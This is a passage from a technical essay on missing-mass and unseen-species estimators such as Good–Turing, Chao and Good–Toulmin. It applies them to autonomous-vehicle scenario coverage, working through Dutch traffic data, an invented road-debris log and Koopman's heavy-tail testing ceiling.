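(sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1))² ≤ (sum of (1 − p)^n) × (sum of p²(1 − p)^(n−2)).

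Replacing the three sums with the averages of f1, f0 and f2 and rearranging gives Chao's formula. The estimate from a single log can still exceed the true number of classes because the counts vary by chance.

Other frequency counts also give lower bounds. Chao and Colwell describe a family of lower bounds on the number of unseen classes, including f1·f2/(3f3), which is only 97 for the Dutch data. They cite a proof by Puig and Kokonendji that, under a broad class of models, the bound using only f1 and f2 is the highest in the family. Chiu and colleagues add a term based on f3 and f4 to Chao's formula, which can raise the bound and bring it closer to the true richness. Celin does not report f4, so this refinement cannot be calculated for the Dutch data.

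Chao and Colwell also work out when the bound is close to the true number. The common classes can differ as much as they like, since they almost never go unseen, but the unseen classes and the singletons need to have about the same average probability. The Dutch data probably fail this condition. Celin's breakdown by number of vehicles suggests that even the rare arrangements differ widely in how often they occur:

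| Vehicles in the 12 cells | Possible arrangements | Seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 66 | 66 |
| 3 | 220 | 215 |
| 4 | 495 | 252 |
| 5 | 792 | 66 |
| 6 | 924 | 4 |
| Total | 2,510 | 616 |

The drivers met about half of the arrangements with four vehicles but fewer than one in 200 of those with six. A typical unseen arrangement has five or six vehicles and is probably much rarer than a typical singleton, so the true richness could be well above Chao's estimate of 789. The usual 95% interval for that estimate, about 731 to 874, accounts only for chance variation in the counts, not for this bias.

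The figure of 2,510 counts every way to fill up to six of the 12 cells. Some of these may never occur on this route, so 2,510 can't be taken as the true richness either. Four vehicles in one lane within 15 metres of the car, for example, would require very dense traffic. On roads with fewer than three lanes, some cells may have no road under them. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) also measures coverage by dividing the classes seen by the classes possible, but it arranges features in a tree so that it can leave out combinations such as overtaking on a road with a single lane. Celin's grid has no rules for leaving out combinations.

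### Allowing for unequal classes

Chao and Shen-Ming Lee published a different approach in 1992 that starts with the case in which all classes are equally common. A catalogue that covers 99.3% of the probability would then contain 99.3% of the classes, so richness would be the number of observed classes divided by 0.993.

Celin's reported results fit 607 observed classes rather than 616, and Celin doesn't explain the difference. Dividing 607 by 0.993 gives 611 classes, which leaves only four unseen, but this estimate assumes that all classes are equally common. If they were, each would occur about 38 times in the log, and 163 singletons would be practically impossible.

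The method therefore adds a correction that grows with the inequality between classes. It measures inequality by the coefficient of variation, γ, which is the standard deviation of the class probabilities divided by their mean. The analyst can estimate γ from the chance that two encounters drawn at random from the log belong to the same class. With N equally common classes, that chance would be 1/N. Inequality raises it, because two draws often hit the same common class. Multiplying the chance by N and subtracting 1 gives γ².

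For the invented log, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The singletons make up 15% of the log, so the catalogue covers an estimated 85% of encounters, and 8/0.85 gives 9.4 classes.
2. The log has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of encounters. Of these, 52 match: 30 pairs of boxes, 12 of cones, 6 of bags, 2 of tyre fragments and 2 of pallets.
3. γ² is 9.4 × 52/380 − 1, or 0.29.
4. The correction is f1/0.85 × γ², or about 1.0, so the estimate is 10.4 classes.

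In the Dutch data, Celin's figures imply that about 1 in 74 random pairs of scenes belong to the same class. With 611 classes, this makes γ² about 7.3, and the correction adds 1,201 classes, for a total of 1,812.

The value of γ² is probably too low, because step 3 uses the estimate that assumes all classes are equally likely. Chao and Lee offer a second version that increases γ² to allow for this, and they recommend it when the variation is large. Here it raises γ² to about 23.7 and the richness estimate to 4,494, which must be wrong because the grid allows only 2,510 arrangements. Types of object have no such maximum, so an analyst who got 4,494 for them would have no easy way to tell that it was too high.

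Much of the trouble comes from the common classes, which account for most of the matching pairs. If the vehicle in the invented example had met 20 more cardboard boxes and nothing else, the first Chao–Lee estimate would rise from 10.4 to 17.5 classes, even though extra boxes are no evidence of seven more unknown classes. Chao's lower bound would stay at about 10, because it does not use the counts of common classes, and the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

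Chao and Mark Yang dealt with this in 1993 by counting every class above a cut-off as known and applying the Chao–Lee calculation only to the rest. A cut-off of 10 encounters excludes the boxes from the calculation and lowers the estimate for the enlarged log to 9.9 classes. Ten is a common choice and the default in Ji-Ping Wang's SPECIES package for the programming language R.

Celin uses a cut-off of 10 for an easier test with up to three vehicles, but raises it to 150 for the full data to bring the result closer to the first Chao–Lee estimate. With the higher cut-off, the Chao–Yang method gives 1,182. Celin says a smaller cut-off would have given a lower figure. Because Celin chose the cut-off partly to make the two methods agree, any similarity between their results is not independent evidence that either is right.

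The easier test includes only arrangements of up to three vehicles. The grid allows 299 of these, and the drivers met 294. Five classes occurred once, 12 twice and eight three times.

| Method | Estimated classes, out of 299 possible |
|---|---|
| Observed classes, no correction | 294 |
| Chao's lower bound | 295 |
| Chao–Yang, cut-off 10 | 295 |
| Chao–Lee, first version | 306 |
| Chao–Lee, second version | 307 |

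All of the estimates are within 3% of 299, but the test is too easy to show that the methods work. Reporting the 294 observed classes comes closer than either Chao–Lee estimate. The methods are useful when many classes are missing, but their estimates then differ by thousands.

Celin suggests watching how the estimates change as the log grows. With up to three vehicles, the estimates settle and the numbers of classes met once, twice and three times fall towards zero. With up to six vehicles, those numbers are still rising at the end of the data, so Celin concludes that the estimates have not settled and that TNO should collect more data. This is a sensible warning about richness, but the missing mass need not be rising too, because f1 can grow while f1/n falls.

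### 99% or 25% complete

The estimates of richness look irreconcilable, yet all of them are compatible with the same missing mass. Spreading 0.70% evenly over the unseen classes shows how:

| Basis for the total | Total classes | Unseen classes | Average probability of each unseen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao's lower bound | 789 | 173 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Chao–Yang, cut-off 150 | 1,182 | 566 | 1 in 81,000 |
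| Chao–Lee, first version | 1,812 | 1,196 | 1 in 172,000 |
| Every arrangement the grid allows | 2,510 | 1,894 | 1 in 272,000 |
| Chao–Lee, second version | 4,494 | 3,878 | 1 in 557,000 |

It is hard to distinguish between these possibilities with a log of 23,412 scenes. A class with a probability of 1 in 172,000 has about a 13% chance of appearing in it, and one with a probability of 1 in 272,000 has about an 8% chance. Because no finite sample can rule out a large set of classes with tiny probabilities, *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* assumes that every class has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum were one in a million, for example, a missing mass of 0.70% could contain at most about 7,000 classes.

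The Dutch data are therefore about 99% complete by probability (1 − 163/23,412) and 25% complete by number of classes (616/2,510). The second figure weights all classes equally, whether they occur hundreds of times or may never occur. The 283 classes that occurred three times or fewer make up nearly half of the catalogue but only 1.9% of the scenes.

The 25% also depends heavily on where Celin stopped counting vehicles. Allowing all 12 cells to be full would raise the number of possible arrangements to 4,096. If none of the recorded scenes contained more than six vehicles, completeness would fall to 15% without any change in the traffic or the recordings, while the estimated missing mass would remain 0.70%.

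Celin also tries weighting the classes by importance. Arrangements with up to three vehicles count double, on the grounds that injury crashes are more likely in free-flowing traffic. This raises completeness from 24.5% to 32.4%. But within each of the two groups, a common arrangement still counts the same as one that never occurs.

The figure by number of classes is useful to someone who wants to simulate every arrangement and needs to know how many there are. TNO collects scenarios partly to create tests. The grid lists the possible arrangements, which is better for that purpose than a statistical estimate. No such list exists for objects on the road, so even this use would depend on an estimate of richness that could be wrong by a factor of several.

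A safety argument should start from the missing mass, because it determines how often a vehicle will meet something outside the catalogue. About seven of the next 1,000 scenes on the Dutch route should show an unseen arrangement, whether 173 or 1,894 such arrangements remain. Celin takes completeness of just over 50%, the highest of the three statistical estimates, as a reason to collect more data. But the missing mass is small, so almost all of the traffic already consists of known arrangements.

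Even at 99.3% completeness, a vehicle can meet new arrangements often if scenes change quickly. Celin doesn't give the total distance driven, but if each of the 20 drivers completed one lap, they covered about 570 miles, and the novelty rate would be 163/570, or one new arrangement every 3.5 miles. De Gelder and colleagues use 60 hours of driving by 20 drivers, which may be the same recordings. At the route's average speed, 60 hours would be about 2,060 miles, or one new arrangement every 13 miles.

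## How large the error of the estimate can be

The absolute error of an estimate is the difference between the estimate and the true missing mass, and the relative error is that difference divided by the true missing mass. An estimate that is too low by 0.0001 is accurate enough for a linguist who finds that about 2% of the words in new text are missing from a word list, because the error is one two-hundredth of the 2%. But if a developer wants to show that at most one encounter in 100 million is with a class outside the catalogue, the same error is 10,000 times the target. Safety work needs a small relative error because new classes that turn up ten times as often as estimated cause ten times the estimated harm.

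### Limits that hold for every distribution

Most of the theory concerns absolute error. Statisticians have proved limits on it that hold whatever the mix of common and rare classes, provided that encounters are independent and the roads stay the same. David McAllester and Robert Schapire published an early one in 2000. As Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) give it in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, the estimate and the missing mass differ, with probability above 1 − δ, by at most

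2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) × (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ)).

For the 23,412 scenes in Celin's Dutch traffic data, the bound on the error at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is 55 percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the estimate is 0.70%.

McAllester and Luis Ortiz obtained a much tighter bound in 2003 for the missing mass alone. The missing mass exceeds its expected value (the average over many logs of the same size) by ε or more with probability at most e^(−nε²). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 20/n), which is 1.1 percentage points for the 23,412 Dutch scenes and about 0.005 percentage points for a billion scenes. In 2013, Daniel Berend and Aryeh Kontorovich tightened the bound for the opposite error. The missing mass falls short of its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−1.92nε²), which gives 0.8 percentage points for the Dutch scenes.

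The analyst doesn't know the expected value either. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) prove in *The Missing Mass Problem* that it can fall arbitrarily slowly as encounters accumulate if the number of classes is unlimited. If there are at most N classes and the number of encounters, n, is greater than N, the expected value is at most N/(2.718n). That gives 3.9% for the 2,510 arrangements in Celin's grid. For 1,000 types of object, lowering this limit to one in 100 million would take 37 billion encounters. Nobody has a reliable value of N for objects on the road.

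The estimate f1/n has to stand in for the expected value, and it has an error of its own. Replacing one encounter in a log changes the number of singletons by at most two. It follows from a standard inequality that f1/n falls short of its own average by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ, and the same holds for an excess. For the Dutch data at 95%, this is 1.6 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala (2024), who use the estimator in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to study how often language models make false statements, add the two errors together. Doing the same for an upper limit alone gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

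missing mass ≤ f1/n + 2.41 × √(ln(2/δ)/n).

The second term is 3.0 percentage points for the Dutch data, so the upper limit is 3.7%. For the invented log of 20 loose objects, the term is more than 100 percentage points, so the upper limit excludes no possible value. For a billion encounters, the term is about 0.015 percentage points, which is 15,000 times the target of one in 100 million.

### Narrower limits from the frequency counts

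These limits are wide because they have to cover the worst distribution. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate the estimator's mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, as approximately

(1/n) × [2f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)],

averaged over possible logs. They show that its largest value over all distributions lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and Skorski (2021) proves in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* that 0.608/n is correct. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.51 percentage points for a log the size of Celin's. The worst case is a world with about 1.17n equally common classes, where the missing mass is around 43%. That is nothing like the Dutch route. Putting Celin's actual counts (163 singletons and 77 classes met twice) into the formula gives a typical error of only 0.076 percentage points.

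Skorski also works out the worst case when the number of classes has a known maximum. With 2,510 arrangements, the largest typical error for Celin's data falls from 0.51 to about 0.19 percentage points.

When the missing mass is small, the relative error (the typical error divided by the estimate) is approximately √(f1 + 2f2)/f1, which does not depend on n. It depends on how many rare classes the log contains, so a longer log helps only if it contains more of them. The relative error is about 11% for the Dutch data and about 85% for the invented log, which has three singletons. The formula becomes unreliable when f1 is small, because it omits terms about as large as the contribution of a few singletons.

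*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) proves limits like those of McAllester and Ortiz, but with a width that depends on the expected frequency counts. The standard deviation of the missing mass is at most about √(2f2)/n, or 0.05 percentage points for the Dutch data. The limit on how far the missing mass can exceed its expected value uses the number of classes met at least twice, of which Celin had 453. With the observed counts in place of the expected ones, that limit is 0.33 percentage points instead of 1.1. The paper also limits the error in f1, and adding that limit gives an upper limit of about 1.4% for the missing mass.

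| Method | Upper limit for the Dutch data at 95% |
|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire's limit | 56% |
| McAllester and Ortiz's limit plus the estimator's own error | 3.7% |
| Ben-Hamou and colleagues' limits, with observed counts | 1.4% |
| Mean squared error formula, assuming a bell curve | 0.82% |

The first two figures hold for any distribution. The third treats the observed counts as the expected ones, and the fourth also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is reasonable with 163 singletons but not with three. All four assume that scenes are independent. Celin's are unlikely to be, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the last two rows suggest.

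### A log with no singletons

If every class in the log occurs at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but the true missing mass can still be positive. For example, if canoes make up one encounter in 1,000 and every other class is common, a log of 1,000 encounters could contain no canoes and at least two of every other class. The estimate would then be zero, while the true missing mass would be 0.001.

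| Canoes in the log | Share of logs | Estimate | True missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 | 0.001 |
| One | 37% | 0.001 | 0 |
| Two or more | 26% | 0 | 0 |

The mean estimate and the mean missing mass are both about 0.00037, so the estimate is almost exactly right on average. But it is usually wrong for any single log, because it is zero when the canoe is missing and positive only when the canoe has already appeared.

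The general limits still apply when f1 is zero, but they are just as wide. For a billion encounters without a singleton, the upper limit is again about 0.00015. Lowering it to one in 100 million would take about 215 quadrillion encounters.

The missing mass can exceed a few times 1/n even when a log of n encounters contains no singletons. Suppose traffic cones make up 62.8% of encounters and 62 other classes make up 0.6% each. About 40% of logs of 1,000 encounters then contain no singletons. About one in seven of those logs lacks at least one class, so its missing mass is 0.6% or more. A developer who used 3/n as a 95% limit would get 0.3% and would be wrong in about 14% of the logs without singletons, rather than the intended 5%.

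### Driving on with a fixed catalogue

A fresh sample gives a much stronger limit. The developer closes the catalogue, drives on, and counts encounters with classes outside it. Because the catalogue no longer changes, its missing mass is a fixed number p. The chance that m further independent encounters bring nothing new is (1 − p)^m. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For large m this is very close to 3/m, the "rule of three", because ln 20 is 2.996. If 300 fresh encounters bring nothing new, the missing mass is below 1% at 95% confidence. With 300 million, the limit is one in 100 million.

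The limit from the fresh sample shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The limits from the original log shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, because they have to allow for distributions in which the missing mass is large and varies a lot between logs. With a fixed catalogue, if the missing mass were large, the fresh sample would almost certainly contain objects from missing classes.

The test still gives an upper limit if the vehicles meet a few objects from classes outside the catalogue. The limit is about 4.7/m after one such encounter, 6.3/m after two and 7.8/m after three. The developer can then add the new classes, and the limit still holds for the larger catalogue because additions can only lower the missing mass. The developer must choose the starting point in advance, because every log ends with a stretch after the last discovery, and a count started there would always find no new classes.

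The methods make very different demands for a target of one in 100 million:

| Method | Encounters needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General upper limit from the original log | 215 quadrillion | Below the target at 95%, if there are no singletons |
| Good–Turing estimate with 100 singletons | 10 billion | Near the target, with a relative error of about 14% |
| Fresh sample with nothing new | 300 million | Below the target at 95% |
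| Fresh sample with one new encounter | 474 million | Below the target at 95% |

The 14% in the second row assumes that 2f2 is about equal to f1, as in the Dutch data. The fresh-sample figures leave out the encounters needed to build the catalogue. The invented log has 20 encounters with loose objects on the roadway in 400 miles. If only those count, a fresh sample of 300 million encounters would take 6 billion miles at that rate.

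The catalogue must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the missing mass were exactly one in 100 million, there would be only a 5% chance of finding nothing new in 300 million encounters. For that chance to be 90%, the missing mass would have to be about one in 2.8 billion. A failed test therefore does not show that the target has been missed, and a developer might have to extend the driving several times over.

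The estimate also depends on noticing the new objects. If the perception system and its reviewers recognise only half of the encounters with classes outside the catalogue, the limit doubles to 6/m. This dependence is a serious weakness when the fleet's own detector does the checking.

A developer who can't collect more data can set part of the log aside before anyone looks at it. In the invented log, the first ten encounters contain five classes, and three of the ten set aside are with classes other than those five. That gives an upper limit of 61% for the missing mass. This limit is loose, but ten encounters can't give a much tighter one, and the general limit for all 20 didn't exclude any possible value.

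If the Dutch catalogue were fixed and the drivers recorded another 23,412 independent scenes, about 163 should show an arrangement outside it. The missing mass would then be between about 0.59% and 0.81%, allowing for ordinary sampling error. A fresh sample is useful even when it contains many new encounters, because the estimate no longer depends on singletons, the arrangements seen only once.

### No estimator works for every distribution

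Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that, without a fresh sample, no formula can keep the relative error small for every distribution, however long the log.

One example uses classes whose probabilities fall by half at each step, with most steps split between two classes. Suppose one such pair, canoes and sofas, makes up a share q of encounters, and all rarer classes combined also make up q. On one set of roads, canoes account for a quarter of the pair's share and sofas for three quarters. On another set, the proportions are reversed. If a log contains canoes and every more common class, but no sofas and nothing rarer, the missing mass is 0.75q + q = 1.75q on the first roads and 0.25q + q = 1.25q on the second. Any formula that uses only the log gives the same estimate for both, so the estimate must be off by at least one sixth of the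 true value on one of the two sets of roads.

The proof also shows that logs of this kind keep occurring as the sample size grows. For any estimator, Mossel and Ohannessian construct a distribution on which the estimator's relative error does not converge to zero, by choosing which class in each pair is the rarer one. They prove only that this error exceeds 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, though they made no serious attempt to improve these numbers. No estimator can therefore be guaranteed accurate on every distribution, but the theorem gives little information about how wrong an estimate will usually be.

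Good–Turing does much worse than that minimum on such distributions. If each class is half as common as the one before, a log has about 1.4 singletons on average, whether it contains a thousand encounters or a billion. With n encounters, the estimate can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, and it is 0 for the roughly 19% of logs that have no singletons. Both the estimate and the missing mass shrink as n grows, but their ratio doesn't converge.

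Ben-Hamou and colleagues found that the relative error of Good–Turing tends to zero if the expected number of singletons grows without limit. Power-law tails, in which the number of classes keeps growing as a power of the number of encounters n, meet this condition. So do some lighter tails, but they must be heavier than a tail in which each class is half as common as the one before. For power laws, the variation in missing mass between logs, as a fraction of its expected value, shrinks roughly like n^(−α/2), where the tail exponent α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, cutting this fraction to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many encounters.

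This complicates a safety argument. If few rare classes remain unseen, the missing mass and the number of singletons are both small. The small missing mass is good for safety, but with so few singletons the estimate has a large relative error. If new classes keep appearing, the developer can measure the missing mass well but may find that it is too high.

Further assumptions can reduce the error. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the analyst knows that each class is a constant fraction as common as the one before, estimating that fraction is enough to estimate the missing mass with small relative error. There is no comparable law for objects that fall off lorries, and a developer who assumed one would be relying on it for the very classes that are missing from the data.

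### Improved estimators

In *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2025) use a computer to search for better estimators. They first show that the expected missing mass is almost exactly an alternating sum of the expected frequency counts, whose first term is f1/n. Using the whole sum removes nearly all of the bias but barely changes the overall error. For 100 encounters and 100 equally common classes, the bias falls from 0.0037 to practically zero, but the mean squared error stays at about 0.00235 because nearly all of it comes from chance variation.

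The expected missing mass can also be written in many other ways, using counts from the whole log and from its earlier parts, and each way leads to a different estimator. Lee and Böhme's program repeatedly alters a set of candidate estimators and keeps those with the smallest predicted error for the given log. Predicting the error requires assumptions about the unseen classes, which the program bases on Good–Turing and Chao's lower bound.

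The main tests used six distributions with 100 classes each. The new estimators' mean squared error averaged 76% of Good–Turing's for 50 encounters, 79% for 100 and 87% for 200. At 80%, the typical error is about 11% smaller, which helps but doesn't replace collecting more data. Searching for an estimator took about a minute per log. When Lee and Böhme applied an estimator found with 100 encounters to logs ten times as long, its mean squared error was 95% to 99% of Good–Turing's. When they sampled from a dataset of which character speaks in Shakespeare's plays, the figure rose from 71% for 100 samples to 98% for 500. Fleet logs are far larger than any of these, so the gain for driving may be slight.

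Other recent work is more useful for related problems than for this one. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) reduces the chance variation in the Good–Turing estimate by using the relative probabilities of the items already seen. This works when those probabilities can be calculated from a formula, but developers have none for objects such as ladders and mattresses. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each further sample lowers the missing mass, and use this to decide when to stop querying a language model. The expected reduction per encounter is about 2f2/n², so 1,000 more scenes would lower the missing mass in the Dutch data by about 0.03 percentage points.

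*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) estimates the probability that the next object resembles a class met exactly k times, rather than belongs to one, where k is at least 1. For k = 1 in the invented log, this is the probability that the next object resembles a ladder, a shopping cart or a mattress. Yi proves that the mean squared error for 10,000 encounters is at most 0.0024, about a third of the previous limit, for any similarity rule chosen in advance. This could help a developer measure how often vehicles will meet objects that resemble classes with only one example. The bound does not cover the missing mass, which corresponds to k = 0.

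Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for large n, no estimator can keep its mean squared error below about 0.25/n for every distribution. The corresponding worst-case figure for Good–Turing is 0.608/n. Even the best possible estimator would therefore need about 2.5 quadrillion encounters to guarantee a typical error of one in 100 million. The proof uses distributions with one common class and an enormous number of very rare ones, which together can hold up to half of the probability, so estimation may be much easier on a road with a small missing mass. To rely on this, a developer needs either evidence about the tail of the distribution or a fresh sample.

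## Whether new classes become rarer as mileage grows

If the roads do not change, the expected missing mass falls as the log grows. It equals the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all classes, where p is a class's share of encounters and n is the number of encounters logged. Each further encounter multiplies a class's term by 1 − p. If a vehicle meets objects at a steady rate per mile, the novelty rate falls in the same proportion.

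How fast the expected missing mass falls depends on how common the classes are. After 10,000 encounters, a class that makes up 1% of encounters contributes practically nothing, because the log almost certainly contains it. A class with a probability of one in a billion contributes almost its full probability, which is tiny. The contribution is largest between these extremes. Setting the derivative of p(1 − p)^n to zero gives 1 − p = np, so the contribution peaks at p = 1/(n + 1), where the vehicle would expect to meet the class about once in the whole log. The peak is just under 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. If K classes exist, the expected missing mass is therefore at most K/(en), and ten times as many encounters reduce this limit to a tenth.

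For any n above K, Berend and Kontorovich construct a distribution whose expected missing mass is within about 20% of the limit when K is large. It has one common class and K − 1 rare ones, each with a probability of 1/(n + 1). No single distribution stays near the limit as n keeps growing, because the rare classes eventually turn up. If the rarest of 1,000 classes has a probability of one in a million, the expected missing mass after 20 million encounters is at most about two in a billion, while the limit, K/(en), is 18 in a million.

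### Koopman's two cases

The number of classes can matter far more than how often surprises happen today. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) compares two worlds in which a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. One world has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Koopman's surprises include extreme weather and strange behaviour as well as unusual obstacles, so the classes here are types of situation, not only of object.

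A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises in either world. With 100 types, each turns up ten times on average, and the chance of missing a given type is e^(−10), or 0.000045. With 100,000 types, each has only about a 1% chance of turning up at all. The Good–Turing estimator, with surprises as the encounters, separates the two clearly:

| Average after a billion miles | 100 types | 100,000 types |
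|---|---|---|
| Surprises | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types seen | 100 | 995 |
| Types seen exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate (singletons / surprises) | 0.00005 | 0.99 |
| Miles per surprise of an unseen type | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

A single log from the 100-type world would usually contain no singletons, giving an estimate of zero. About one log in 22 would contain one singleton, giving 0.001. Both estimates are far from 0.99. Koopman also gives the figure of 1.01 million miles between surprises once the developer has fixed every type seen in the test, and calls this no real improvement.

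A developer could distinguish the two worlds well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, the estimate would be around 0.37 if there were 100 types and almost 1 if there were 100,000. Ten million miles would be too few, because even with only 100 types, ten surprises would all be of different types about 63% of the time.

The 100,000-type world is also the worst case for that many types, at least for a log of 1,000 surprises. Berend and Kontorovich prove that when the number of surprises n is no greater than the number of types K, the expected missing mass is highest, at about e^(−n/K), if all types are equally common. The novelty rate in this world eventually falls sharply, but only after about a trillion miles, 1,000 times as many as with 100 types.

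Real roads more plausibly have both kinds of surprise. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 types that each occur once per 100 million miles, and half from 50,000 types that each occur once per 100 billion miles. The rate of new types would halve during the first 500 million miles, from 1 to 0.5 per million miles. Between one billion and ten billion miles, it would fall only from 0.50 to 0.45. Koopman calls this sort of limit a testing ceiling. In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he argues that such a ceiling could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them.

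### Heavy tails

In a heavy tail, very many rare classes together hold a substantial share of the probability. The usual model is a power law, in which the number of classes with probability at least x grows like x^(−α) as x shrinks. The tail exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α means a heavier tail.

Sorting the classes into bands, each covering probabilities half as large as the band before, shows how this affects the missing mass. Each band holds 2^α times as many classes as the previous one. With α = 0.5, it has 1.41 times as many classes, each half as common, so its total probability is 0.71 times as large. A log of n encounters contains most classes much more common than 1/n and few that are much rarer. Doubling the log therefore removes roughly one more band from the missing classes and leaves 0.71 times the missing mass. In general, each doubling multiplies the missing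 mass by 2^(α−1), so it falls as n^(α−1).

Ben-Hamou and colleagues state the exact result, which Samuel Karlin proved in the 1960s. The numbers of distinct classes and singletons both grow like n^α, apart from a factor that changes more slowly than any power of n. Dividing the number of singletons by n again gives n^(α−1), apart from the same factor.

| α | Missing mass after doubling the data | Data needed for a tenfold fall |
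|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 times as large | 18 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as large | 100 times as much |
| 0.8 | 0.87 times as large | 100,000 times as much |
| 0.9 | 0.93 times as large | 10 billion times as much |

The exponent determines how fast the missing mass falls, not how large it is. A fleet with a heavy tail could still have a missing mass of only one in a million. More driving would then reduce the missing mass very little, but the fleet might not need to reduce it further.

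Under a power law, the share of observed classes that are singletons approaches α, so f1 divided by the number of observed classes is a simple estimate of α. Eriksson recommends this ratio and notes that Corbet had already found it roughly constant over time in his butterfly data. Corbet's final counts give 118/620, or 0.19. Celin's traffic arrangements on the Dutch route give 163/616, or 0.26. If α stayed at 0.26, reducing the missing mass of these arrangements from 0.70% to 0.07% would take about 23 times as many scenes.

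The ratio is always between 0 and 1, whether or not the tail follows a power law. In the invented log of 20 loose objects it is 3/8, or 0.375, although only 12 classes exist and the ratio would fall to zero as the log grew. The number of classes seen twice provides a check, because under a power law f2/f1 should be close to (1 − α)/2. For Corbet's butterflies, this predicts about 48 species caught twice, but he had 74, which suggests a lighter tail than a power law. For the Dutch data, it predicts 60 arrangements seen twice, but the data contain 77.

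### Forecasting new classes

Good and Toulmin's forecast needs no assumption about the tail. It uses the frequency counts to predict how many new classes a further stretch of data will contain, where t is the length of that stretch divided by the length of the existing log. Suppose a class should occur λ times on average in the existing log. The chance that it is missing there but appears in the new data is

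e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) × (tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − ...).

The chance that the class occurs exactly i times in the existing log is e^(−λ)λ^i/i!, and adding this up over all classes gives the expected value of f_i. The expected number of new classes is therefore

t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − ...

with the expected counts in place of the observed ones. Schmitz and Rahmann set out the same steps for new data as long as the old, where t = 1. For two more years in Malaya, the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which gives the forecast of 75 species.

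For 10% more driving on the Dutch route (about 2,340 scenes), the first three terms are 16.3, −0.8 and 0.04, which add up to a forecast of about 16 new arrangements. Later terms would be too small to matter.

Eriksson gives a margin of error for the forecast, which had been an open problem. For t up to 1, he estimates the variance by adding t^(2i) to the forecast for each class met i times. The 95% margin is about ±8 arrangements for the Dutch forecast and about ±52 species for Corbet's. He also proves that over this range the formula's worst-case mean squared error is at most twice the lowest any method could achieve. The formula still works when whole drives are the independent units, although the error can grow with the number of classes one drive may contain.

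Beyond a doubling of the data, the formula fails badly. The invented log shows how, since its true class probabilities are known:

| Further encounters | t | Good–Toulmin forecast | True expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2 | −74 | 2.4 |

At t = 2, the cardboard boxes, which occurred six times, contribute −2^6 = −64 to the sum, although a class this common should hardly affect a forecast of new classes. The formula is still correct on average over many logs, as Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu explain in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, but the multipliers t^i grow so quickly that chance differences in the counts of common classes outweigh the rest of the sum. Cutting the sum off at a fixed term does not solve the problem, because the last term kept can then dominate.

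Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted found a better approach in 1976, which reduces the later terms gradually. It multiplies the term for classes met i times by the chance of at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). For the invented log at t = 2, a rule from Orlitsky and colleagues gives k = 4, so the weights are 0.80, 0.41, 0.11 and 0.01 for classes met one to four times, and zero for the rest. The forecast becomes 4.8 − 3.3 + 0.9 − 0.2, or 2.2 new classes. This is close to the true 2.4, but partly by luck, because the log has only three singletons.

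Orlitsky and colleagues gave the first proof that this works and found weights with a better guarantee. Their methods can forecast up to a multiple of log n times the existing data, and they prove that no method can go further for every distribution. For a million encounters, the natural logarithm is about 14. The guarantee limits the error only as a share of all further encounters, as if each one could bring a new class. Leaving constants aside, with a million recorded encounters it allows a typical error of about 1% of the further encounters at t = 2 and 32% at t = 10, which is over three million classes. Errors on real data are usually much smaller, but a safety argument can't rely on that.

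Eriksson's 2026 method has a much better worst-case guarantee for forecasts beyond a doubling of the data. He tested its 95% prediction intervals on eight distributions, using about 1,000 observations to forecast how many new classes would appear in about 5,000 more. The intervals contained the true number of new classes about 95% of the time for seven of the distributions and 78% of the time for the other. Intervals from Orlitsky and colleagues' method contained it between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the distribution.

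Forecasts much further ahead require an assumption about the tail. Under a power law, multiplying the data by some factor multiplies the number of classes by that factor to the power α. Favaro and Naulet developed a near-optimal forecasting method based on this in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021). Eriksson finds that setting α to the share of observed classes seen only once has the same theoretical accuracy and usually does better on real data.

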